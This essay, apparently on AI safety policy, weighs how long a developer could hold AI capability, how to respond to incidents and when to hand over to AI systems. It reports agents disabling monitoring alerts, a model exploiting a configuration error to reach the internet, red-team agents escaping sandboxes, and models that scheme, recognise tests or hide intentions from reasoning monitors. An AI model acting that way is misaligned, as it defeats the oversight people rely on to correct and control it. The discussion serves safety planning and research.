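Risk also depends on the choice of tasks. Staff can give systems clear limits and reward them for reporting that a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI is now expanding this kind of training. For open alignment questions that may have no solution, a project could set a time limit and count a good account of what failed as completing the task.

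The project could also run its systems intensively for four months of each year, then have people spend the other eight checking the results and deciding what to try next. It would lose less than two-thirds of its progress, because checking limits the pace anyway. Suppose that running the systems accounts for 0.7 percentage points of a 1% yearly risk, and theft and other dangers that continue while the systems are off account for the other 0.3. The yearly risk would then fall to 0.53%, and the ten-year total from 9.6% to 5.2%. However, many copies would be running at once during the busy months, which would make them harder to monitor.

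Finally, the project needs a weaker system to fall back on. If the staff spend a week every few months working only with this system, they will find out which tools depend on the stronger one and keep some of their own skills. The fallback must pass the same behavioural tests, because an older model can behave worse than its successor, as Sol did compared with Astra.

### When to step down

An incident should change the estimate of risk far more than a quiet year does. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that the system had a hidden flaw. Suppose a flawed system is five times as likely as a harmless one to be caught hiding something. One such incident raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 36%, and the risk over the next ten years from 6.5% to 23%. A project with a 5% risk budget could not continue as before.

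People who have just had an incident will find reasons to carry on, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing in July. The project should therefore write down its responses before the hold begins. They might look like this:

| Observed trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| One system goes beyond its authority and monitors catch it at once | Stop the run and find the cause |
| Several systems do so together, or staff find out more than a day late | Halve the number of copies and check recent work for damage |
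| A system hides what it has done or interferes with its monitors | Lock the system away and continue with the weaker one |
| The weaker system does the same, or staff cannot explain the trouble | Stop using AI for research until they can |

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for single alerts. After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a rule also protects against staff growing used to warnings, because nobody has to argue for stopping.

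The third row of the table is already realistic. In October, OpenAI said that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts, and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

A fixed trigger gives staff a reason not to report trouble, because they could lose their best system if they do. A separate team should count the incidents, and outsiders should investigate the worst ones, as METR recommends. The team can also measure how many incidents it misses by planting harmless fake ones. If the monitors catch half of the fakes, ten observed incidents probably mean about twenty real ones, and the project should set the trigger at half the number of incidents it is willing to tolerate.

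## Keeping a hold politically alive

A hold that keeps its systems safely contained can still end early if the government, the firm running it or voters lose patience. How long they would accept it probably depends on how capable the systems are. The project could freeze AI at roughly today's level, at a near-human level, or at or above the level of top experts, where *AI 2040*'s Plan A would pause.

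### The temptation grows with the level

Some advocates of stopping at once think that a pause at human level would be both harder to achieve and more dangerous. Systems that can do most people's work are worth far more money, so investors and lobbyists would fight harder against a pause. Systems that speed up safety research would also speed up capability research, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. One person with the latest model might then do work that used to take a team of specialists, and governments would struggle to catch people doing it in secret. Society would also have changed in ways nobody can foresee, so a plan to stop then relies on institutions that may no longer work as they do now.

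One of these advocates also offered the best reply to the argument. Many people already dislike AI, and they will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs. Their anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi (2026) points to Covid, when governments suddenly adopted policies that had seemed impossible, such as imposing lockdowns and handing out trillions of dollars.

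Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would prepare for such a moment by having critics and supporters of a slowdown agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%. The critics would become more open to a slowdown if enough of the triggers occurred. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, since developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

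The reply helps least at today's level, where most people still have their jobs. Angry voters might also prefer a tax on AI companies or a law that reserves some work for people, because a hold on capability would not bring back jobs that existing systems have already taken.

### The money at stake

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, AI companies' spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by about 170%. In a standard investment model, that spending raises GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030. The 5-point figure is the more useful benchmark because the higher ones assume further productivity booms. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, 5 points is $1.5 trillion a year.

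A hold at today's level would sacrifice only part of this, since firms could keep finding new uses for existing systems. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that even if capabilities froze today, AI would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting much stronger models would lose the most.

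At near-human level, the firm has a system that could do much of a skilled worker's job. Every month it reserves that system for internal safety research, it gives up the income the system could earn. One commenter on the argument for stopping at once worried that a stock-market listing would make a pause even harder, and Anthropic was preparing to list this autumn.

### Plan A's offer to voters

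Plan A would freeze AI's abilities at top-expert level but let people use the systems widely. It argues that such a hold is easier to bear because the economy keeps growing. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

In the scenario, the countries in the agreement limit growth in their output of robots and computing power to fourfold a year, and economic growth to one doubling a year. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, explains that governments auction permits for this capacity and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend. In 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million, and a permit for one costs about $200,000.

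If the government sold all 80 million permits in one year at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. That is close to the $45,000 dividend for 2032 that *Plan A by AI 2040* cites. The $16 trillion is also more than half of what the American economy now produces in a year.

Scott Alexander gives different figures on Astral Codex Ten. After adjusting for falling prices, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. He writes that the dividend follows the production of computing power, but if computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows only 16-fold in two years. The remaining factor of four would have to come from higher permit prices or a larger share for citizens.

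In a footnote quoted by a reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. With only 8% of Americans still in paid work, voters would depend on the dividend and might punish a government that put it at risk.

Voters might still choose to end the hold. The dividend comes from permits that limit robots and computing power, and smarter AI would make each permit more valuable. A voter who wanted a larger dividend would have a reason to keep those limits but lift the ceiling on capability.

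The other part of the offer is shared access. Companies in the agreement publish their research methods, so competitors in other countries catch up and no single firm controls the best systems. Kokotajlo compares the resulting market to packaged food, with transparent ingredients and many similar products. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that publishing research would dramatically cut AI companies' profits compared with an unrestrained race.

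### Doubts about the offer

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, does not expect 50% growth in 2032. He thinks Plan A's economic model moves too fast from AI that can perform tasks to robots that firms can legally use in place of almost all labour. The writers reply that they have argued for fast growth at length and that Krier does not address their arguments. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* expects growth of 30 to 60% a year under the weaker limits he thinks likely, compared with a little over 80% in the scenario.

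Even 30% annual growth would make an economy about 14 times as large after ten years, so on the reviewer's numbers the offer would still work. Much slower growth would be a bigger problem. thezvi agrees with those who say it would hardly change what countries should do to stay safe. But it would affect whether voters put up with the plan, because a government cannot pay large dividends out of ordinary growth.

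The reviewer also worries about the timing of the robot cap, which the scenario sets for 2032. Without regulation, he expects a large shock to employment in 2031. Republicans and Democrats might then split over the cap, with Democrats demanding a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. He would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

Krier's deeper objection is that officials who decide which research to allow and who collect money from scarcity would have the tools for repression. The writers answer that the American government can already inspect data centres and block companies' sales, and that their plan would let the public see what the government sees. That is a fair answer about information, but it does less to address the permits, which would make most households dependent on state payments.

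The writers still prefer Plan A to Plan S, a full shutdown, partly because they expect people to abandon an agreement that offers them nothing. Nate Soares, who favours a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

### How long developers paused in 2026

No developer has tried a hold lasting years, but two of them stopped some of their work in 2026.

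| What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, August | Two weeks | OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, September | 11 days | Repairs after OpenAI's own agents tested its defences |
| Some of Anthropic's riskier training environments, summer | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
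| The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model | Planned for November, moved to January | Still postponed in December |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later.

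Outsiders did not decide when the pause ended. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

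OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in the autumn. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so shelving one model did not hold capability down for long.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop some of its work at short notice. They provide little evidence that one could sustain a long hold, because they were short, customers could still use the models already on sale, and the companies expected to resume. OpenAI's pauses also followed embarrassing incidents. In the third year of a hold without incidents, managers would find it much harder to explain why the systems should stay restricted.

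### What Americans and their government want

Most Americans would like AI development to go more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

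In another poll, for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of respondents said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. But 50% said AI was good for them personally, so a hold that took away the tools people already use would probably be unpopular.

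Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). That preference is closer to a rising ceiling than to an early stop. Their answers don't show how long they would accept a freeze or what they would give up for it. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about electricity bills or their children's schoolwork, and may lose interest in a hold once those worries ease.

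President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Such a promise is weaker than a law because the companies that make it also judge whether they have kept it. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI, which could lead to limits but does not impose any.

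AI had become an issue in the midterm campaign by October. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from his policy, especially on data centres. Most supporters of both parties thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Support for regulation is therefore broader than the president's position suggests, but campaigning against data centres falls short of agreeing to freeze capability.

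### How long agreements last

The START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal give a rough idea of how often such agreements fail. The first START treaty took effect in 1994, and Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018 under a new president.

Counting START as ending in 2023, that makes two collapses in about 30 years of operation, or 6.6% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have an 82% chance of lasting three years and about a 50% chance of lasting ten. Adding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lowers the yearly rate to 2.3% and raises the ten-year chance to about 80%. Three treaties are far too few for a firm estimate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also survived North Korea leaving in 2003 and building nuclear weapons, but a hold on AI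 might not survive a single serious defector.

A ten-year hold would also have to outlast at least two American presidential elections. Kokotajlo thinks an agreement would work better as constant cooperation than as a signed treaty that each side carries out alone. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together even though the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. That alliance ended soon after the common enemy was gone, so the comparison suggests that the two countries would cooperate only while both were afraid.

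In the tenth essay of his series, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect an agreement to go slowly to be more stable than an arms race would suggest. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush too, but if the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to your own risk of dying, and you would probably rather wait. Each side then has a reason to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to. But a leader who considers the danger a hoax would not believe in the added risk and might rush whatever the other side did.

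Better training methods would strain the agreement even if both sides wanted it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a frozen leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A project with the 1.5% of chips that Plan A estimates a country could hide would take four years.

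The writers' own estimate of more than a decade is for a harder goal, an intelligence explosion that brings a decisive advantage. Progress would also slow with fewer people and chips. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably keep anyone from building world-ending systems for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

Plan A tries to make breaking the agreement less rewarding. If the agreement collapses, the two sides are supposed to destroy the data centres built since it began. Otherwise, Kokotajlo warns, a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times the computing power of the old one. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* admits that he does not know how to analyse this threat.

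### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith supports restraint, but his main worry is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or forbid new systems without owning any, as aviation authorities certify aircraft they do not build. Countries have no neutral body that they all trust to see their secrets. Governments may therefore merge their AI work into one project, or one country may use its military strength to make the others stop.

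A race-free project is close to the case he fears, since one organisation would build the systems and decide who could use them. He suggests splitting oversight among independent bodies, giving powers an end date and requiring openness. An end date could conflict with safety, though, if it came before the project had finished its research.

He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries. Inspectors who judged whether the leader's next system was safe would see its methods, and some might pass them on. Plan A avoids leaks by publishing everything, which requires the leading country to give up its advantage at the start. But China might refuse a deal that preserved that advantage. One critic, in reactions collected by thezvi, thinks China could accept equality in AI but not a deal that locked in American superiority.

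Restraint has benefits beyond alignment. Carlsmith notes that extra time could help societies protect their checks and balances before powerful AI arrives, so he does not claim to know whether restraint would concentrate power more than an unrestrained race would.

### Three levels compared

The durations in this table are rough judgements from the evidence above, and they assume that a government enforces the hold.

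| Level of the hold | Main source of support | Main pressure to end it | Plausible duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's systems | Fear of what comes next, with little change to daily life | The danger still looks distant, and investors want a return | A few years |
| Near-human systems | Anger about lost jobs | Huge profits, with no large dividend yet to share | One or two years |
| Top-expert systems | Visible danger and a generous dividend | Dependence on AI, and the appeal of still smarter systems | Several years if growth is as fast as Plan A assumes, otherwise perhaps months |

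The middle level may be the hardest to sustain, because AI would be good enough to take many jobs but might not yet produce enough growth to pay for compensating the workers who lose them. It is also where a project gains a large research speedup. A project that wants to hold there should therefore arrange the compensation before reaching that level, while it still has voters' goodwill.

Sharing access would help at every level, but it brings back the danger of misuse by outsiders. In the earlier example, a project that opened its systems to the public would have to hold 13 points lower on Epoch's index or find much stronger safeguards.

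The project could instead share its results by giving away medicines that its systems helped design or selling narrow tools that cannot pursue goals of their own. Carlsmith thinks these harmless uses would make a plan for restraint more likely to win support, though he expects them to provide less of the benefit of general AI than their advocates hope.

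## Deciding when to end the hold

A hold has no natural end, so the project has to keep deciding whether to continue it. Suppose its board meets every six months to review the research, the incidents and the state of the outside world, and then chooses among four options.

| Choice | Main reason for it | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Research is still reducing the transition risk quickly | Easy, but the time is gone |
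| Move up a step | Safeguards and tests are ready for the next level, and research needs a stronger system | Fairly easy, if the stronger system has not escaped or leaked |
| Hand over to the systems | People trust them to manage further development better than people can | Possibly impossible |
| Step back to a weaker system | A serious warning, or too little research for the danger | Easy |

Moving up and handing over are separate decisions, because the project can build a stronger system and keep people in charge, or hand over without first raising general capability. Handing over at the current level requires systems that meet the minimum handoff level. If AI stays bad at conceptual research, that minimum would rise, according to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, and a project holding at a safe level might have no system that meets it.

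### When another year stops paying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting is worthwhile as long as another year removes more transition risk than it adds in standing risk. This rule assumes that the project cares only about surviving both risks.

In symbols, p is the transition risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it and s is the standing risk, both as continuous yearly rates. The project should stay as long as

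r × p > s × (1 − p).

The factor (1 − p) is there because a catastrophe during the hold costs nothing extra if the transition would have failed anyway. The two sides are equal when

p = s / (s + r).

In the earlier example, a year near the threshold produces 5 units of progress, and the transition risk halves every 10 units, or every two years. This makes r about 0.347. A standing risk of 1% a year makes s about 0.010. The project should hold until the transition risk has fallen to 0.010 / 0.357 = 2.8%, which takes 8.3 years from a starting risk of 50%.

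The eighth year cuts the transition risk from 4.4% to 3.1%. The ninth is less worthwhile because it cuts that risk by 0.9 points while the standing risk adds about 1 point.

| Standing risk per year | Progress per year | Transition risk at which to leave | Length of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 units | 2.8% | 8.3 years |
| 1% | 2 units | 6.8% | 14.4 years |
| 3% | 5 units | 8.1% | 5.3 years |
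| 3% | 2 units | 18% | 7.4 years |

The second row uses the more realistic fourfold research speedup. A project with ten years would run out of time before it reached the stopping point. In the last row, the hold is dangerous and the research is slow, so the odds at the end are poor. Leaving at 18% is then the best choice available, but it is still far from safe.

The exact end date has a fairly small effect on the outcome. In the first row, the chance of coming through both dangers is 89% after an eight-year hold, 84% after four years and 88% after twelve. Ending the hold four years early lowers that chance more than three times as much as holding four years too long. A project that is unsure of its estimates should lean towards holding longer, if its time budget allows.

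The rule compares only staying with leaving, but stepping back to the early level can be better than both. After eight years near the threshold, the project in the example could spend its last two years at the early level, where the standing risk is 0.1% a year. The transition risk would fall from 3.1% to 2.6%, while the standing risk would add only 0.2 points.

### A policy that responds to tests

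Binder's rule requires the project to know its transition risk. Bostrom assumes in the last of his models that the project doesn't know this risk and has to learn about it from tests.

The system's true chance of causing a catastrophe starts at one of seven values, which the project considers equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research then lowers the risk in the phases described earlier, quickly at first and slowly later. The project runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. A system whose risk is r at that moment fails the test with probability r.

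Suppose AGI is available today. By the first test, after about two months, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the project's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. A second pass, at about seven months, lowers it to 13%, but the chance that the system's initial risk was 80% or higher is still about one in ten. If research cuts the risk by only 5% a year after the initial burst, the third test comes after 1.7 years and the fourth after six. The tests therefore become less frequent just when the project most needs to know whether to keep waiting.

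Bostrom calculates the best policy, which specifies whether the project should launch or wait for every combination of date and test results. The table gives the average wait after AGI arrives under this policy, as listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column assumes a different true initial risk for the system, which the project doesn't know.

| Years until AGI exists | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
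|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.6 years | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 5.1 months | 6.1 months | 10.5 months | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 | 3.9 months | 5.3 months | 9.2 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

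These rows assume that research cuts the risk by 5% a year, both before AGI and in Phase 2c. At 10% a year, the waits range from 1.6 to 6.1 years if AGI exists today, and from zero to 5.4 months if it takes 20 years. Bostrom describes the seven values as applying when AGI arrives, but his average risks at launch fit only if research before AGI has already lowered those values. The waits are shorter in the lower rows because of this earlier reduction.

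In the top row, even a system with a 1% risk waits 1.4 years, because the project has to find out that it is safe. A project that already knew this would launch at once. The most dangerous systems wait six times as long as the safest, whereas a fixed date would make them all wait equally long.

Testing can make the launch later and safer, or earlier and riskier. In the top row, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With the faster research, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The project accepts this slightly higher risk because it wastes less time on systems that were safe all along. These launch risks are far above the 2.8% in Binder's rule, mainly because Bostrom counts the people who die of other causes during the wait.

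A project without rivals can use this structure without adopting his ethics. Before the hold begins, it can write down which results would lead it to stay at its current capability level, move to a higher one or return to a lower one, and how much each result would change its estimate.

### What the systems must show before a handoff

In their Redwood Research post, Greenblatt and Stastny set out what a handoff requires. The AI systems must not be scheming, and they must do a good job on work that nobody can check. This work includes aligning their successors, handling dangers from outside, and deciding when to make AI more capable. The systems must also remain open to correction by some group of people, who would still make the decisions about humanity's long-term future.

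The suggested standard is that the AI systems' judgement matches that of the best human experts in safety research. The systems would have to maintain that standard through the equivalent of decades of work, without drifting as they reflect and learn. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that nobody really knows what standard is enough.

The first systems don't need to be perfect if they are good enough to improve the next ones. Greenblatt and Stastny call the range of starting points where this holds the "Basin of Good Deference". Each generation in the basin makes its successors wiser and better aligned, but errors may grow if the first systems start outside it. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. They put the chance that systems with a good start manage the risks at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's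 lead over outside dangers.

Their order of work is to rule out whatever would make tests misleading, then test behaviour, then improve the results without training to the test. Good test results mean little without the first step, which covers scheming, systems that act differently because they can tell they are being tested, and people who tamper with the training data.

A handoff can also happen in parts. People could let the systems run the experiments and choose training methods while keeping strategy for themselves. This is attractive for a project without rivals, which can watch how one delegated task goes for a year before delegating another.

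### Handing over at a low level without hurrying

Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability level. Weaker systems would be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, and people would have a better chance of recovering if the handoff turned out to be a mistake. Stronger systems would work faster, but Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that this matters. If people need months to prepare a safe handoff, it makes little difference whether the systems afterwards work 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

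They also suspect that developers will prefer the more dangerous course of building stronger systems, because it feels like a continuation of their current work and so less alarming than giving up control. A developer may therefore keep raising capability and put off the handoff until its systems are too strong for anyone to trust.

This argument supports handing over at a lower level of capability much more strongly than it supports handing over sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny wrote mainly for a developer in a rush, and they say that gaining more time for safety work would be highly preferable.

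One reader of their argument guessed that a company three months ahead of a dangerous rival would need 25 to 125 years' worth of conceptual progress to handle the situation, or 100 to 500 times what it could do in that time without AI. He thought careful supervision might allow a tenfold gain but not a hundredfold one, so people would have to stop checking the work. Spread over ten years, the same work would require a speedup of only 2.5 to 12.5 times, a range that includes the fourfold middle estimate for near-human systems. He admits that the figures are guesses, but a project with a decade may be able to do much of this work while people remain in charge.

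A project without rivals has another reason to be cautious about ending the hold. AI systems that accept correction will obey whoever corrects them. If the project's leaders do the correcting, a handoff gives a few people an obedient workforce of experts, with no competitor to restrain them. Before the handoff, the leaders should share this authority with an outside body, because they would have little reason to do so afterwards.

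### If nobody solves alignment

Plan A lets the hold continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo expects to need this provision. Overall, he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

Binder's rule implies the opposite. If research stops reducing the transition risk, r is zero, and under the rule the project should end the hold at once, however bad the odds. A constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe certain, so in this model any gamble is better than waiting forever.

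The conflict depends on the assumption that the standing risk can't fall. Suppose research stalls with the transition risk at 20%. If the standing risk is 1% a year, the hold will have accumulated the same 20% risk after 22 years. At the early level, where the standing risk is 0.1% a year, this takes 223 years. Holding indefinitely is therefore much easier to defend at a low level of capability than at the top-expert level where Plan A pauses. A project that has stopped making progress should step back to a lower level and use the extra time to look for a different approach.

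### Whether the evidence is good enough

In Bostrom's tests, a dangerous system cannot pass more often than its risk implies, but real systems may recognise a test. If a system that should fail could hide its failure half the time, a pass on the first test would lower the estimated risk to 34% rather than 24%.

Repeated testing can make the tests less reliable even when no system is trying to cheat. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy of using many different tests to catch misalignment, then looking for the cause, rewinding the training and trying again. According to the essay, each round selects a little for models whose misalignment the tests miss. A handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three tests, but a project with excellent versions of every test on the essay's list could plausibly go through thousands.

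The more training attempts a project needs before a model passes its tests, the less it should trust the result, because repeated failures suggest that training rarely produces an aligned model. Suppose the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass has a 9% chance of being misaligned, and it usually takes one or two attempts to get there. If only a tenth of attempts do, the chance is 47%, and it takes about five attempts on average.

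A monitor can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for plans that the answer conceals. This works only if the model needs the written text to think and doesn't learn to keep its intentions out of it.

The *Putting up Bumpers* essay expects written reasoning to be only partly transparent, which limits how much it can help. A decision to hand over depends on finding no bad signs, and finding none is less informative if the system can hide them.

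The loss is large compared with the stopping point in Binder's rule. Suppose the project thinks there is a 10% chance that its system has a hidden flaw that would be fatal after a handoff. If monitoring would reveal 80% of such flaws, a clean record lowers the chance to 2.2%, just below the example's stopping point of 2.8%. If monitoring would reveal only 30%, a clean record lowers the chance only to 7.2%. The project could spend eight years on excellent research and still be unable to show that it had succeeded.

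Anthropic wants to combine reasoning monitors with tools that examine a model's internal activity, so that a deceptive system would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity. These tools matter more if written reasoning becomes less reliable. According to the essay, the whole strategy will probably start to fail once systems are far better than people at reasoning about safety, so it is better suited to approving a handoff at near-human level than a jump far beyond it.

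The project could also require readable reasoning before moving to a more capable system. At each review, testers would instruct copies of the system to sabotage harmless tasks and count how often monitors caught them from the reasoning text alone. If monitors caught a candidate system less often than the current one, the project would retrain the candidate or continue the hold.

No experiment during the hold can test the systems that come after it. Reed writes that Resolution, a research group, plans to supplement experiments on today's models, which fall short of superintelligence, with scaled-down experiments and mathematical models of problems that arise above human level. These might show that one family of training methods fails against a certain obstacle while another succeeds. A project could use such a result to choose its next step, but the result would be reliable only to the extent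 that the mathematical model resembles the real system.

### How the decision goes wrong

One way to fail is to let capability drift upward without deciding to. Better tools, narrow training and slightly larger models can each seem too minor for a board vote, and staff may already follow the systems' advice on nearly everything by the time someone proposes a handoff. The remedy is to make holding the default and require a vote for any measured gain beyond the agreed limit and for any new task that people stop checking.

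A project can also lower its standard as its time runs out. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that a handoff might eventually look better than the alternatives even when it is "extremely risky". This can be rational. If an agreement has a 20% chance of collapsing each year and half of such collapses end in catastrophe, the standing risk in the example rises from 1% to about 11%, and the stopping point rises from 2.8% to 25%. But impatient leaders could use the same calculation as an excuse. People who don't want the next system should therefore estimate the outside danger, and the board should record that estimate separately from the test results, so that anyone can see whether the hold ended because the systems became safer or because the deadline got closer.

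The opposite mistake is to find no evidence sufficient. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. At each launch date, people think "not today". This can happen without anyone being inconsistent, if each new group of decision-makers is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competitors would normally prevent this, and Bostrom worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body, the two cases where a long hold is possible.

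In the example, nothing would stop such a project from holding for 20 years, which would lower its chance of success from 89% to 82%, or for 30 years, which would lower it to 74%. A board that votes to hold past the stopping point should have to state which estimate it no longer believes and what test would change its mind.
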